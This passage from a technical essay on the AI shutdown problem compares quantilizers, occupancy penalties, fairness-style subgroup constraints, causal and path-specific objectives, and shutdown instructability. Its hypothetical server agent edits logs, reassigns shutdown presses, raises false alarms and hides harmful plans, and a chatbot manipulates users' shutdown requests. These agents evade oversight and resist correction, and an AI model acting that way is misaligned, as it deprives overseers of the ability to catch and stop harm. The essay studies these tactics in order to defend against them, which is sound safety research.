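No event may become more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was. An agent under a marginal constraint can concentrate its shutdowns on particular losses up to a similar limit, but here the limit protects the overseers.

The quantilizer, an agent designed by Jessica Taylor at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), satisfies this rule. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that it starts from a base distribution over actions, such as how likely a person would be to take each one. It ranks the actions by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction *q*, keeping their relative probabilities the same. No action therefore becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was under the base distribution. The same bound applies to anything an action leads to, including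 any combination of events, and to the expected value of any cost that is never negative. A 0.1-quantilizer therefore has at most ten times the expected cost of the base distribution, even if nobody has specified the cost.

Suppose a single action sets the agent's plans for all hundred nights, and the base distribution produces the baseline table. The overseers then fail to stop harmful plans on two nights in a hundred. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.5 can raise this to four at most, so if ten nights have harmful plans, the overseers still stop at least six of them. With *q* = 0.2, the limit is ten nights, and the agent could hide all ten harmful plans. The bound is much more useful for rare disasters, since even with *q* = 0.1, a probability of one in a million can rise to at most one in 100,000.

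The rule doesn't limit how much less likely an event can become, so if it covered only presses, the probability of a press on a harmful night could fall to zero. The rule protects the overseers because it also covers the event they want to avoid, a harmful plan that nobody stops.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, examines when the guarantee holds. Let *k* be the most that the base distribution loses, on average, through things the agent's stated goal leaves out. If those omissions can only make matters worse, a quantilizer achieves at least

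E[stated utility] − *k*/*q*

and no other strategy has a better guarantee. *When to use quantilization*, a post on the same question, gives the intuition: teachers may forget to mention some possible failures, but should not leave out mistakes that they often make themselves. If the omissions can be large in both directions, however, only pure imitation of the base distribution has a guarantee. The demonstrators' hidden losses may then be acceptable only because of hidden benefits, and a quantilizer could keep the losses without the benefits.

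Carey also tested quantilizers on three games with a misleading score. In one, a simulated hopping robot earned points for leaning forward, although the real aim was to travel far without falling. Agents that maximised the score exploited it in all three games, and the quantilizers outperformed them on the real measure. But only one quantilizer, with *q* = 0.01 in the hopping game, clearly beat simple imitation. In the other two games, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation, even in pinball, the only game where the guarantee applied.

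Such modest results are expected because the bound also applies to good outcomes. If people following the base distribution would find a cure once in a million attempts, a 0.1-quantilizer would find it at most once in 100,000. Quantilizers also need a good base distribution. MIRI notes that they do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

Quantilizers also do badly in repeated games. If a quantilizer with *q* = 0.5 chooses separately each night, a particular sequence of ten nights can become 1,024 (2<sup>10</sup>) times as likely. The post *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to sequences of decisions under the assumption that costs are independent, and gives an efficient algorithm for computing the policy. That assumption excludes harms that come from a combination of nights.

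### Limiting which states an agent visits

Research on reward hacking has led to a related rule. An agent hacks its reward when it scores well on the stated reward, called the proxy, but badly on the true reward, which reflects what the designers want. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) call a proxy reasonable if it correlates with the true reward in the situations that some base policy visits. Optimising the proxy can lead the agent into unusual situations where the correlation breaks down. In a traffic simulation, for example, an agent rewarded for average speed blocked the highway's on-ramps, so cars on the highway sped up while those on the ramps stayed stuck.

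The standard remedy, common in training chatbots, penalises an agent for choosing actions with different probabilities from the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues penalise differences in the occupancy measure instead, which is the expected share of time the agent spends in each state taking each action, with later steps counting for less. They compare two occupancy measures with the chi-squared divergence, which for a joint distribution is

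χ² = Σ *Q*(*x*, *y*)² / *P*(*x*, *y*) − 1

If the proxy and the true reward have correlation *r* under the base policy, they prove that

true improvement ≥ (1/*r*) × (proxy improvement − √((1 − *r*²) χ²))

where each improvement is in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy. The agent can't do worse than the base policy if the proxy improves by more than the square root. This requires *r* to be positive, so it offers no help with the server agent if the harm is serious, because that agent's goal gives the highest value to the most harmful plans.

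Chi-squared divergence is stricter than relative entropy about rare events. We can compare the measures by setting each limit just high enough to allow the reassignment in the server example, then calculating how likely a one-in-a-million event could become.

| Limit that just allows the reassignment | Highest probability of the rare event |
|---|---|
| Relative entropy of 0.246 nats | about 27,000 in a million |
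| Chi-squared divergence of 0.727 | about 850 in a million |
| No event more than 5 times as likely | 5 in a million |

The choice between penalizing changes in actions and changes in states made a large difference in a simulation of insulin treatment, where the proxy reward put too much weight on saving money. An agent that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the base policy's actions, yet the patient's glucose ended up far outside the healthy range. With the best setting of each chi-squared penalty, the true score was −74,800 when the penalty applied to actions and −47,600 when it applied to states and actions together. The base policy scored −72,600, and an agent trained on the true reward scored −43,400. Penalties on occupancy also did better than penalties on actions in simulations of traffic, a pandemic and tomato watering.

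If a state's description includes both harm and shutdown, the occupancy measure records how often they occur together. But it pools all the steps of a run, so it doesn't record which steps occur in the same run. Suppose an agent switches off the backups on the first night in a tenth of runs, and wipes records on the second night in a tenth of runs. Both happen in one run in a hundred if the two are independent, but in ten in a hundred if the agent always does them in the same runs. The occupancy measure is identical in both cases unless the second night's state includes whether the backups are on.

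Leaving dependence across time unconstrained does no damage in the formal setting of Laidlaw and colleagues, because the true reward there is a sum over single steps and so depends only on the occupancy measure. It matters when harm depends on a combination of events that the state doesn't record. Designers can add the missing information to the state, but they have to know what is missing.

Another option is to limit the relative entropy of the whole run, which also constrains dependence across time. By the chain rule, if the world responds to actions in the same way under both policies, this total is the sum over steps of the expected relative entropy between the agent's action probabilities and the base policy's. The usual penalty weighs the average per step against the average reward, and a small average can add up over a long run. At 0.001 nats per step, for example, 10,000 steps come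 to 10 nats. But a strict limit on the total would hardly let the agent depart from the base policy at all.

### Requiring the rate to hold in many groups

Research on fairness in machine learning has dealt with the same gap between marginal and joint constraints. Many fairness rules require that a classifier, a program that labels people "positive" or "negative", treat broad groups alike. In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (2017), Kearns, Neel and colleagues describe a population with equal numbers of black men, black women, white men and white women. A classifier labels black men and white women positive and everyone else negative. Half of each sex and half of each race get a positive label, but no black women or white men do.

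The two arrangements of servers with missing backups, described earlier, have the same structure. Separate rules for harmful nights and for nights without backups would allow both, although in one arrangement the overseers stop every plan that would do permanent damage and in the other they stop none.

Kearns and colleagues respond by requiring approximate equality for every group *g* in a very large family. Adapted to shutdown, with the baseline in place of the average over everyone, their condition is

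P(*g*) × |P(shutdown | *g*) − baseline P(shutdown | *g*)| ≤ *γ*

If the groups stay the same size, the left side is the change in the joint probability of shutdown and *g*. A limit of 0.01 would rule out both the reassignment, which changes this probability by 0.08 for harmful nights, and the switch between the two arrangements, which changes it by 0.02 for harmful nights without backups.

The condition is hard to check because the number of groups doubles with each added yes-or-no attribute. Kearns and colleagues count 2<sup>*d*</sup> groups for *d* attributes, which is 262,144 for 18. They prove that finding a violated group is as hard as weak agnostic learning, a standard problem in learning theory that involves finding a rule that predicts noisy labels slightly better than chance. No known method solves that problem quickly in every case, even for simple kinds of group. But ordinary learning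 methods often work on real data, and when they do, they also work for finding violated groups.

Their algorithm is a game between two programs. The Auditor looks for the group with the largest violation, and the Learner adjusts the classifier to reduce its errors and the violations found so far. They tested it on predicting which of 1,994 American communities had high rates of violent crime. They defined the groups by 18 attributes, mostly related to race, and aimed to equalise false positive rates. The results ranged from a 12% error rate with a violation of 0.025 to a 21% error rate with no violation.

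*An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2018) tested whether making a classifier fair on each protected attribute separately also makes it fair to smaller groups defined by combinations of attributes. In three of four datasets, a classifier trained this way was much less fair to the smaller groups than one trained to be fair to them directly. The exception was a dataset of law school records, which had only four protected attributes. Having few attributes doesn't guarantee a small gap, though, since a census dataset with three showed a large one. A recent survey, *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), likewise reports that common fairness methods often satisfy marginal constraints while violating intersectional ones.

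Full protection sometimes added little error. On student records, the group method removed all the unfairness its Auditor could find, with a 2% increase in error. On the crime data, the method reduced the violation from 0.026 to less than 0.005, while error rose from 12% to 16%. For a group that makes up a tenth of the population, that reduction would shrink a gap of 26 percentage points to less than 5.

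But allowing a violation of 0.005 gives only a weak guarantee for shutdown. The condition multiplies each gap by the size of the group, so at *γ* = 0.005 it permits any change in situations rarer than one in 200. Overseers who care about a disaster that threatens one night in a thousand need a limit well below 0.001.

Kearns and colleagues also note that their Auditor relies on shortcuts and may miss the worst group. Unlike their classifiers, a capable agent that gains from reassignment has a reason to favour groups that the auditor would miss, and it can use any distinction that it can make and the auditor can't. No audit can cover every possible group, because any imperfect classifier would then fail for being unfair to the group of people it gets wrong.

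### Following the danger instead of the baseline

Equal rates are not always the right aim, even within the right groups. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) describes a forecaster who gives each of ten days an 80% chance of rain in one city and a 20% chance in another. It then rains on eight days in the first city and two in the second. The forecasts were as good as they could be, but the first city's mayor can complain that its sunny days were given a much higher chance of rain than the other city's. Requiring equal treatment of sunny days would make the forecasts worse. Similarly, overseers should press more often during risky work, and that will include more needless presses.

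Hébert-Johnson and colleagues propose multicalibration instead. Within each group in a chosen family, the cases to which a predictor assigns probability *v* should have a true average probability within *α* of *v*, apart from a few exceptions. For shutdown, the predictor could estimate the danger of each night's plan, and the overseers could press the button when the estimate is high. The number of presses would then fall if the agent became safer.

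This protection reduces accuracy only slightly. They prove that a multicalibrated predictor can come within 6*α* of the best predictor in any given class, measured by average squared error. Their general algorithm takes time proportional to the number of groups, and any much faster method would have to solve weak agnostic learning, the same problem that arises in the work by Kearns and colleagues.

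The guarantee covers only groups that someone can identify from the data, and the agent may control the data. If the agent edits the logs so that all nights look the same, a predictor that assigns every night a 10% chance of harm is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help the overseers choose when to press. A separate rule has to protect the logs.

### Should the probability stay the same at all?

The forecasting example supports a broader objection, which a commenter raised against Thornley's theorems on shutdown. A good agent removes the reasons for shutting it down, so the probability that the shutdown button is pressed should fall, ideally to zero. An agent required to keep this probability constant might stir up fears about AI while quietly doing good. It might even get rid of people, whose reactions are hard to predict, and replace them with a random number generator that presses the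 button at the required rate. The commenter concludes that the constraint should protect the link between bad outcomes and button presses. If the agent hides the button and everyone is unhappy, it should shut down for certain, rather than with the same probability as before.

Thornley agrees that agents shouldn't keep the probability of shutdown constant in all situations. His first theorem applies only where the agent can influence only that probability. In those situations, an agent that preferred one available action to another would resist or seek shutdown, so it should have no such preference.

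This answers the objection to the theorem, but it leaves open what the agent should do in other cases. In practice, an agent can rarely change only the chance of a press, since the same log entry may inform the overseers, save disk space and make a mistake less likely. The table compares six ways the hundred nights could change, two of them from the objection. The last column gives the largest factor by which any of the four combinations of press and harm becomes more likely.

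| Change from the baseline | Presses | Harmful plans stopped | Odds ratio | Relative entropy | Largest factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent reassigns the presses | 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 | 0.246 | 5 |
| A random number generator presses | 10 | 1 of 10 | 1 | 0.183 | 4.5 |
| The agent nearly disables the button | 0.04 | 0.04 of 10 | 176 | 0.178 | 5 |
| The overseers stop making mistakes | 10 | 10 of 10 | infinite | 0.043 | 1.25 |
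| Half of the harmful plans become harmless | 6.1 | 4 of 5 | 176 | 0.017 | 1.06 |
| The agent drops the eight harmful plans that the overseers would have stopped | 2 | 0 of 2 | 0 | 0.084 | 1.09 |

The first three changes are bad for the overseers and the last three are good. Requiring a constant probability of a press permits the first two changes and forbids the last two. Requiring constant rates within categories is better, because it forbids all the bad changes and allows harmful plans to become rarer. But it also forbids the final change, where the agent has made eight nights safe without altering any logs. The overseers then stop none of the harmful plans, because the only ones left are the two they always missed, so we can't distinguish this agent from one that hid everything by looking only at the conditional probability.

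The limit on the largest factor sorts all six correctly. A limit of 1.5, for example, allows the last three and forbids the first three, although it would also let the number of unstopped harmful plans rise from two to three. Most of this result comes from a single cell, the one that counts unstopped harmful plans. A rule that only kept this number from rising above baseline would allow and forbid the same ones, and unlike a limit on the whole distribution, it wouldn't forbid useful novelty. But it would leave the agent free to cause needless shutdowns and to choose which harmful plans go unstopped.

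Such a rule needs a definition of harm, and the commenter argues that this makes the button redundant, because anyone who can recognise that the button is still pressed after untrustworthy behaviour must already know what trustworthy behaviour is, and could build an agent that behaves that way. This argument seems too strong, because people can often recognise a harm after it happens, such as the loss of the records, without being able to define it beforehand. But the argument does apply to harms that nobody has thought of, which are an important reason for having a button. A joint constraint protects only the link between shutdown and the harms it lists, so an agent that obeys it can still weaken the link between shutdown and other harms.

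## Would it be better to constrain what the agent causes?

A joint constraint requires a list of the harms it protects against. In *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem*, Wentworth suggests banning the agent from causing switches, which might not require such a list. Under this ban, shutdown would happen in exactly the situations where it would have happened anyway, and nobody would have to say beforehand what makes those situations dangerous.

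### Two outcomes for every situation

To state the ban precisely, we can give each situation two shutdown outcomes. *S*₀ is what happens under the baseline, and *S*₁ is what happens if the agent takes the action it is considering. A switch is a situation in which *S*₀ and *S*₁ differ. In the server example, suppose the two needless presses at baseline stay where they are.

| Under the baseline (*S*₀) | After the agent acts (*S*₁) | Nights out of 100 |
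|---|---|---|
| Press | Press | 2 |
| Press | No press | 8 |
| No press | Press | 8 |
| No press | No press | 82 |

The share of switches is 0.16. This table is a joint distribution, but its two events never both occur, because on any given night the agent either edits the logs or leaves them alone.

Let *a* be the probability of shutdown under the baseline, *b* the probability after the agent acts, and *j* the probability that a situation ends in shutdown either way. The share of switches is then *a* + *b* − 2*j*. The Fréchet bounds limit *j*, so

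|*a* − *b*| ≤ share of switches ≤ min(*a* + *b*, 2 − *a* − *b*)

A marginal constraint makes *a* and *b* equal, so the left side is zero. If both are 0.1, the share of switches can be anywhere from 0, where the agent changed nothing, to 0.2, where it moved every shutdown.

The agent could get around even a strict ban on switches by leaving every press on its original night and moving the harm instead. It would run its harmful plans on eight nights when nobody is looking, and raise false alarms on the eight nights when the overseers would have caught it. Each night's shutdown outcome would stay the same, but the overseers would no longer stop any of the ten harmful plans.

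### Why an experiment cannot count switches

Suppose the overseers run a perfect experiment over an unlimited number of nights. Each night, a coin toss decides whether the agent may act or must follow the baseline. The overseers learn *a* and *b* exactly, but they see only one of the two outcomes each night, so they never observe the joint distribution of *S*₀ and *S*₁.

*Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2000) uses such data to bound how often an event would happen under one treatment but not under the other. For shutdowns that the agent prevents, the bounds are max(0, *a* − *b*) and min(*a*, 1 − *b*), and narrowing them requires more data or further assumptions. If both rates are 0.1, the agent prevents between 0 and 10 shutdowns in a hundred situations and causes the same number as it prevents.

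*What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) gives an everyday version. A website shows some users its old design and others a new one, and half of each group click. The new design may have made no difference to anyone, or it may have led half of all users to click when they otherwise wouldn't have and stopped the other half from clicking. Kallus proves that even infinite data can't show which happened, except in special cases where one of the outcomes is certain for each type of user.

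Sorting the cases narrows the range of possible switches. Kallus applies the Fréchet bounds separately to each type of user and then averages them. If we sort the servers' nights by harm, the experiment shows that no harmful night ends in a press once the agent acts. The agent must therefore have prevented all eight of the original presses on harmful nights. On harmless nights, the two original presses may have stayed or moved. The number of switches is between 16 and 20, instead of 0 and 20.

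Researchers often get a single number by assuming that a change works in only one direction. In epidemiology, for example, they may assume that exposure to a risk never prevents the disease. Tian and Pearl show that the difference between the disease rates with and without exposure is then exactly the share of people affected. For an agent that keeps the rate of shutdown constant, this assumption would imply no switches. But reassignment works in both directions, so the assumption rules out what the overseers want to detect.

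Watching what the agent chooses can reveal more. Suppose the experiment gives a shutdown rate of 10% with or without edited logs, but the rate falls to 2% when the agent decides each night whether to edit. The agent must be picking whichever option avoids shutdown. One of Tian and Pearl's bounds then implies that editing would prevent a shutdown on at least 8% of nights and, because the two experimental rates are equal, cause one on at least another 8%. If the agent kept its overall rate at 10%, this method would not reveal these effects.

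*Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) narrows such ranges using partial knowledge of what causes what, and *Identification of Probabilities of Causation* (2025) gives formulas for outcomes with more than two values, such as the hour of shutdown. Both methods still produce ranges rather than single values.

A simulator can run the same night twice, but the number of switches it produces depends on how it is programmed. Suppose the overseers press with probability 0.1 whatever the agent does. One program might draw a single random number for their decision and use it in both runs, which gives no switches. Another might draw a new number for each run, which gives switches on 18% of nights. Both programs match every possible experiment, so experiments can't settle the choice between them.

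### Goals that the agent cannot influence

Armstrong and colleagues face the same issue with agents that learn their goal as they act. Their "unriggable" condition, described earlier, fixes only the expected goal. They also define a stronger condition, "uninfluenceable", under which facts about the environment determine how likely each goal is to be the right one. The agent can then learn about those facts but can't change what follows from them. In symbols,

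P(*R* | *h*) = Σ P(*R* | *μ*) P(*μ* | *h*)

Here *R* is a reward function, *h* is the history of what the agent has done and seen, and the sum runs over the possible environments *μ*.

In the examples of a child choosing a career and an agent playing chess, each of two goals has a probability of one half. We can count how often the agent's choice changes the goal.

| Example | Share of situations in which the agent's choice changes the goal |
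|---|---|
| The child's parents always agree | 0 |
| The parents answer independently | 1/2 |
| The chess player swaps its rewards before the coin toss | 1 |

All three processes are unriggable, but only the first meets the stronger condition of being uninfluenceable. Independent parents fail it in a world where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". If the child asks the mother, banking becomes the certain goal, so for the process to be uninfluenceable, the facts of this world must make banking right. But if the child asks the father in the same world, medicine becomes certain.

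These switches explain why the simulated child expects 5.2 from asking the father but actually averages 2.45. The researchers treat the mother's answer as correct, and in half of all worlds she would have disagreed with the father. In those worlds, the child spends three steps on the wrong career, loses 0.1 per step, and ends with −0.3. When the parents always agree, asking the father gives a true average of 5.2, because the shortcut no longer changes the goal.

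Armstrong and colleagues prove a partial converse. For any unriggable process, there is an uninfluenceable one with the same expected reward function, if we can redefine the possible environments and the goals that go with them. When the parents answer independently, the redefined goals look odd. If both say "banker", the goal is one and a half times the banker's reward minus half the doctor's. An agent that maximises expected reward behaves identically under either description. Similarly, if two shutdown rates are equal, we can always describe the situations so that nothing has switched. A causal condition therefore constrains the agent only once people have said which facts should determine the outcome, as the researchers did when they chose the mother's answer.

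Their remedy relies on what would have happened without the agent. If people tell an agent to maximise the reward someone will write in an envelope in an hour, it can write the message itself. If they tell it to maximise the reward someone would have written had nobody turned the agent on, it gains nothing by forging the message. But Armstrong and colleagues concede that a process people can modify while the agent runs will almost certainly be riggable, so people have to settle a great deal before they turn the agent on. This fits poorly with a shutdown button, which is there to deal with whatever they failed to settle.

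### Cutting a causal route

Another approach leaves the agent's real influence unchanged but removes part of it from the agent's calculations. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) deals with "delicate" parts of the world, which are hard to specify a reward for and which people or machines can easily damage by deliberately influencing them. A person's political beliefs may be an example. For shutdown, the delicate part would be the overseers' decision to press the button.

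They draw a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. An agent has a reason to control the overseers' decision if a chain of arrows runs from its action, through that decision, to its reward. They break the chain by deleting the arrows that lead into the delicate part from the agent's action and from anything else the action affects. They delete these arrows only in the model that the agent uses to choose. The agent then maximises

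*U*(*a*, *Z*(*ā*))

where *a* is the action it is considering, *ā* is a default action, and *Z*(*ā*) is what the delicate part would have been under the default. Farquhar and colleagues prove that this agent has no "instrumental control incentive" over *Z*, meaning no reason to control *Z* as a means to its reward.

On a harmful night when the overseers would have pressed, the server agent would evaluate an edited log as if they had still pressed, so it would gain nothing by editing. It would also gain nothing from a false alarm on a quiet night.

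An agent with the new objective still responds to what really happens. In one example, an agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 and the short way earns 10, but a person is blocking the short way, and the agent could push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in. The agent with the new objective assumes that the person will stay put, so it takes the long way. If it sometimes acts at random, it may push the person in by accident, and it then takes the short way because the path is clear.

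The designer has to choose a default for the delicate part. Farquhar and colleagues prefer to simulate what would happen under a trusted policy. The designer can also use a rule for how the delicate part usually changes, or assume that it stays as it is. Assuming no change makes little sense for overseers, because their decision should depend on tonight's events, so someone would have to predict what they would do with untouched logs.

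Experiments can't measure this objective over more than one step. Free disk space, for example, may affect both the agent's later work and what the overseers notice. The objective uses the new amount of disk space to calculate the work and the default amount to calculate the overseers' decision, and no real night can have both amounts. Farquhar and colleagues suggest using simulations with additional assumptions, but then the result depends on assumptions about chance like those in the two programs above.

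Causal routes can still distinguish cases that frequencies can't. Earlier, an agent that dropped eight harmful plans looked the same as one that hid them when we considered only how often the remaining harmful plans ended in a press. A ban on switches forbids both, since eight presses disappear either way. A rule about routes could allow the agent to affect presses through what it does but not through what it shows the overseers. It would allow the agent to drop the plans but forbid it to edit the logs. It would also forbid false alarms that keep the presses in place while the harm moves. This rule needs no list of harms, but the agent could still choose a plan because its harm is hard to recognise, such as wiping only a few records each night.

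### Influence without an incentive

An agent with no reason to influence something may still influence it. Farquhar and colleagues simulated a system that recommends articles to users, who become more interested in whatever topics they see. Treating the users' preferences as delicate slowed their drift without a meaningful loss of accuracy. But some drift occurred even when recommendations were random. They conclude that their method is safe only if the delicate part is also "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it, and they think this is hard to prove.

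*Counterfactual control incentives* (Armstrong and Gorman, 2021) argues that the problem can be worse than random side effects. For example, a mobile game matches new players with stronger opponents who carry an expensive sword, so that the losers overrate the sword and buy one. The designers could make the program choose matches as if the player's opinion of the sword would stay the same. But a match also changes what the player knows about the game. If knowledge and opinions change together, Armstrong warns, the program can learn to behave as if it were deliberately manipulating opinions. One of the researchers behind the method agreed that influence could remain as a side effect, and they added "instrumental" to the name of the incentive to make this clear.

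A commenter gave an example in which the method does prevent manipulation. Suppose a website suggests up to five posts in a row and stops when the user doesn't follow a link. Users follow each link to a post about cats half the time. They follow a first link to a post about pandas only 40% of the time, but those who do become so fond of pandas that they follow every later panda link. On average, a series of panda posts gets two clicks and a series of cat posts gets about one. An agent that ignores its effect on opinions suggests cat posts, even though making users fond of pandas would get more clicks.

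On the servers, the overseers could still lose their evidence, as they could under utility indifference. For example, if wiping records produces unusually long logs, an agent that deletes the longest logs to save space will delete the evidence of the harmful nights.

### Shutdown instructability

*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) instead sets a standard for the agent's behaviour and its consequences. In its main example, a chatbot talks to people, half of whom benefit from the conversation and half of whom would be better off without it. If the chatbot doesn't manipulate anyone, the second half ask it to stop. But it can manipulate people so that the first half ask instead. A conversation is worth 1 to someone who benefits from it and −1 to someone who doesn't, and stopping is worth 0.

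| What the chatbot does | Who asks it to stop | For whom it stops | Average benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves people alone and obeys | Those who don't benefit | Those who don't benefit | 0.5 |
| Manipulates people and obeys | Those who benefit | Those who benefit | −0.5 |
| Manipulates people and does the opposite | Those who benefit | Those who don't benefit | 0.5 |

In every row, half of the people ask the chatbot to stop, and it stops for half of the people overall. A marginal constraint therefore permits all three policies, even though manipulation changes every person's request.

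Carey and Everitt call an agent shutdown instructable if it meets three conditions:

- **Obedience.** The agent shuts down whenever people ask, including in cases where they would not normally ask.
- **Vigilance.** The agent makes sure that people ask for shutdown whenever, given what they can see, they should expect continuing to be worse than stopping.
- **Caution.** Shutting the agent down would not leave people worse off than a neutral level of zero, so the agent can't protect itself by becoming indispensable.

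They prove that people then get at least zero utility on average. Where shutdown is better than continuing, vigilant people ask for it and the agent obeys. Elsewhere, continuing is at least as good as shutdown. Average utility is therefore no lower than if the agent had always shut down, and caution ensures that always shutting down would give an average of at least zero.

Unlike a ban on switches, this standard allows the agent to improve oversight, but it may also allow reassignment. Suppose each harmless plan that runs on the servers is worth 1 to the overseers, each harmful plan is worth −5, and a shutdown is worth 0. At baseline, 88 harmless plans and two harmful ones go ahead, for a total of 78. After the reassignment, 80 harmless plans and ten harmful ones go ahead, for a total of 30. The logs of those 90 nights all look the same, and continuing is still better on average than stopping,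 so overseers who don't press count as vigilant. The agent also meets the other two conditions, so it is shutdown instructable even though its value to the overseers has fallen by more than half.

If each harmful plan counted as −20 instead, the total would fall to −120, and vigilant overseers would have to press every night. The standard guarantees that people do no worse than with shutdown, but they could still do worse than with honest logs. Carey and Everitt note that it permits some manipulation if enough good accompanies it, as when an agent cures cancer and also manipulates people into giving it more computing power.

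A further theorem explains why they insist on obedience even though the third chatbot does equally well without it. Suppose people's wishes change but they stay as vigilant as before. Obedience and vigilance together are necessary and sufficient to guarantee that, after any such change, people still do at least as well as they would by shutting the agent down. The third chatbot doesn't guarantee this, because if people came to want it simply to do as they asked, it would do the opposite every time.

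Designers could build the three conditions into the agent as constraints on what it maximises. Carey and Everitt point out that checking vigilance and caution directly would require knowing people's true utility function, and anyone who knew it could tell the agent to maximise it. Even obedience requires a definition of shutdown, which is hard to define if the agent has passed its work to other programs or is running an electricity network that nobody can safely switch off at once.

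They also analyse the causal version of utility indifference, in which the agent plans for both a press and no press but ignores how its early decisions influence which one people choose. They prove that this method produces a shutdown instructable agent if obedience is possible and the policies the method favours are cautious and keep people vigilant. The proof therefore assumes vigilance, the condition that matters most for reassignment. Removing the agent's reason to mislead its overseers may still leave it with no reason to inform them.

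### When every action causes switches

A ban on causing switches also faces a problem known from ethics. In *The paralysis argument*, MacAskill and Mogensen (2019) argue that people who think it worse to cause harm than to allow it should, by their own principles, do as little as possible. Driving to the supermarket slightly delays other drivers. Some of them may conceive a child that day, and a delay of a few milliseconds can change which child is born. That child will grow up to cause some road accidents and prevent others, and so will its descendants. The driver therefore causes some deaths and prevents others, and cannot know which. Some philosophers draw similar conclusions from chaos theory, but MacAskill and Mogensen think chaos theory is irrelevant, because small causes can also have large effects in systems that aren't chaotic.

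An agent is in the same position, because almost anything it does affects who reads which log and when, and so prevents some presses and causes others. Only the default action is certain to cause no switches, so under a strict ban the agent can take no other action.

Allowing a limited number of switches doesn't solve this. Suppose small disturbances randomly redraw the overseers' decisions without changing how likely they are to press on each kind of night. Their decisions would switch on about seven nights in a hundred, and they would still stop eight harmful plans on average. But an agent allowed seven switches could use six to hide three harmful plans and raise three false alarms.

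MacAskill and Mogensen discuss several replies to their argument and find most of them weak, but a safety rule has a narrower purpose than a moral theory. One reply is that unforeseeable effects don't matter. This suits shutdown better than ethics, since an agent can exploit only the effects it can predict. The rule would then require that, given everything the agent knows, *I*,

P(*S*₁ = shutdown | *I*) = P(*S*₀ = shutdown | *I*)

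A slight delay to someone's work satisfies this equation, because the agent can't predict whether the delay makes a press more or less likely. Hiding a plan that the agent knows to be harmful violates it. This is a joint constraint whose categories are as fine as the agent's knowledge, so designers don't have to list them. But *I* has to include whatever the agent's programs will learn later. Otherwise, the agent could satisfy the equation and still set up the log-cleaning program described earlier.

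Another reply is that people don't count as causing harm if it comes about through someone else's voluntary act. This principle would be disastrous for shutdown because pressing the button is a voluntary act, so an agent that deceived the overseers would never count as having caused or prevented a press.

MacAskill and Mogensen favour accepting a demanding duty to improve the long-run future. An agent that followed this advice would act on its own view of what is best overall, and the shutdown button exists in case that view is wrong.

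### Banning only intended switches

Even the rule about foreseeable effects would stop an agent from making its plans safer if it knew that this would lead to fewer presses. A ban on intended switches would permit such by-products of useful work, but it needs a test of intention. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proves that an agent intentionally causes an outcome only if a causal path runs from its decision, through the outcome, to its utility. Cutting that path, as Farquhar and colleagues do, rules out any intention to influence the button. For an ordinary agent, though, the path nearly always exists because shutdown affects what it can achieve, so the condition doesn't settle whether the agent intended a particular switch.

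A commenter on *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* describes a case that seems hard to judge. An AI whose goal is to make money for its owner persuades the government to pay a monthly stipend to everyone who runs such an AI. The stipend makes money for the owner, as instructed, but also gives the owner a reason not to switch the AI off.

Another commenter would answer the question by looking inside the AI, if good enough tools existed, to see whether it had considered its effect on the button and counted that effect as an advantage. When asked about an agent that keeps the probability of a press constant but changes the situations in which presses happen, this commenter extended the test to cover such plans. The first commenter objected that motives can be hidden even from those who have them. Revolutionaries may sincerely want only to overthrow an unjust hierarchy and still end up in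 power, perhaps because evolution gave people habits that tend to win power.

Training could similarly give an agent habits that keep it running when its plans are most profitable, even if it never reasons about shutdown. A test of intention might miss such habits. Carey and Everitt defined their standard by behaviour partly because behaviour is easier to test, without access to the agent's internal workings and without assuming that it maximises anything.

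## Can compliance with a joint constraint be checked?

The amount of data needed to test an agent's behaviour depends on what the rule restricts. Every situation the agent meets is evidence about its overall shutdown rate, but only harmful situations, which may be rare, are evidence about how often harm ends in shutdown.

### How many situations a test needs

Suppose auditors want to know a shutdown rate to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence. An inequality proved by the statistician Wassily Hoeffding gives a number of independent observations that is always enough:

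*N* = ln(2/*α*) / (2*ε*²)

Here *ε* is the largest acceptable error and *α* is the probability of exceeding it. With *ε* = 0.01 and *α* = 0.05, *N* is 18,445, however varied the situations are.

If a joint constraint sets a separate rate for each of 1,000 categories, the auditors need 18,445 observations in every one of them.

| What the auditors want to know to within one point | Situations needed, on average |
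|---|---|
| The overall rate | 18,445 |
| The rate in each of 1,000 equally common categories | 18 million |
| The same, with 95% confidence in all 1,000 rates at once | 53 million |
| The rate in a category that occurs once in 100,000 situations | 1.8 billion |

An agent that met a million situations a day would take five years to supply the data for the last row. The rarity of a category matters more than the number of categories, because *N* grows only with the logarithm of the number of rates that must all be right at once.

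Some questions can be answered with less data. For example, 299 requests without a failure are enough to show with 95% confidence that an agent ignores fewer than 1% of shutdown requests. But if the requests that matter occur once in 100,000 situations, auditors have to wait for about 30 million situations to see that many. They could stage the rare situations instead, but the agent may behave differently in real ones.

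Comparing with the baseline takes even more data, because the auditors must also observe the default action. Estimating the difference between two rates as precisely as a single rate takes twice as many observations of each, or four times as many in total. Even with unlimited data, they could learn only the rates in each category, not the switches.

### What an average can guarantee

Statisticians have studied the gap between overall and individual guarantees in work on conformal prediction. This method turns a model's single prediction into a set or range of answers that contains the true one with a chosen probability, called the coverage. It scores past cases by how badly the true answer fitted the model's prediction. For 90% coverage, it finds the threshold that about 90% of those scores fall below and then, for a new case, includes every answer that scores below it. The guarantee holds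 for any model, as long as past and new cases come from the same distribution.

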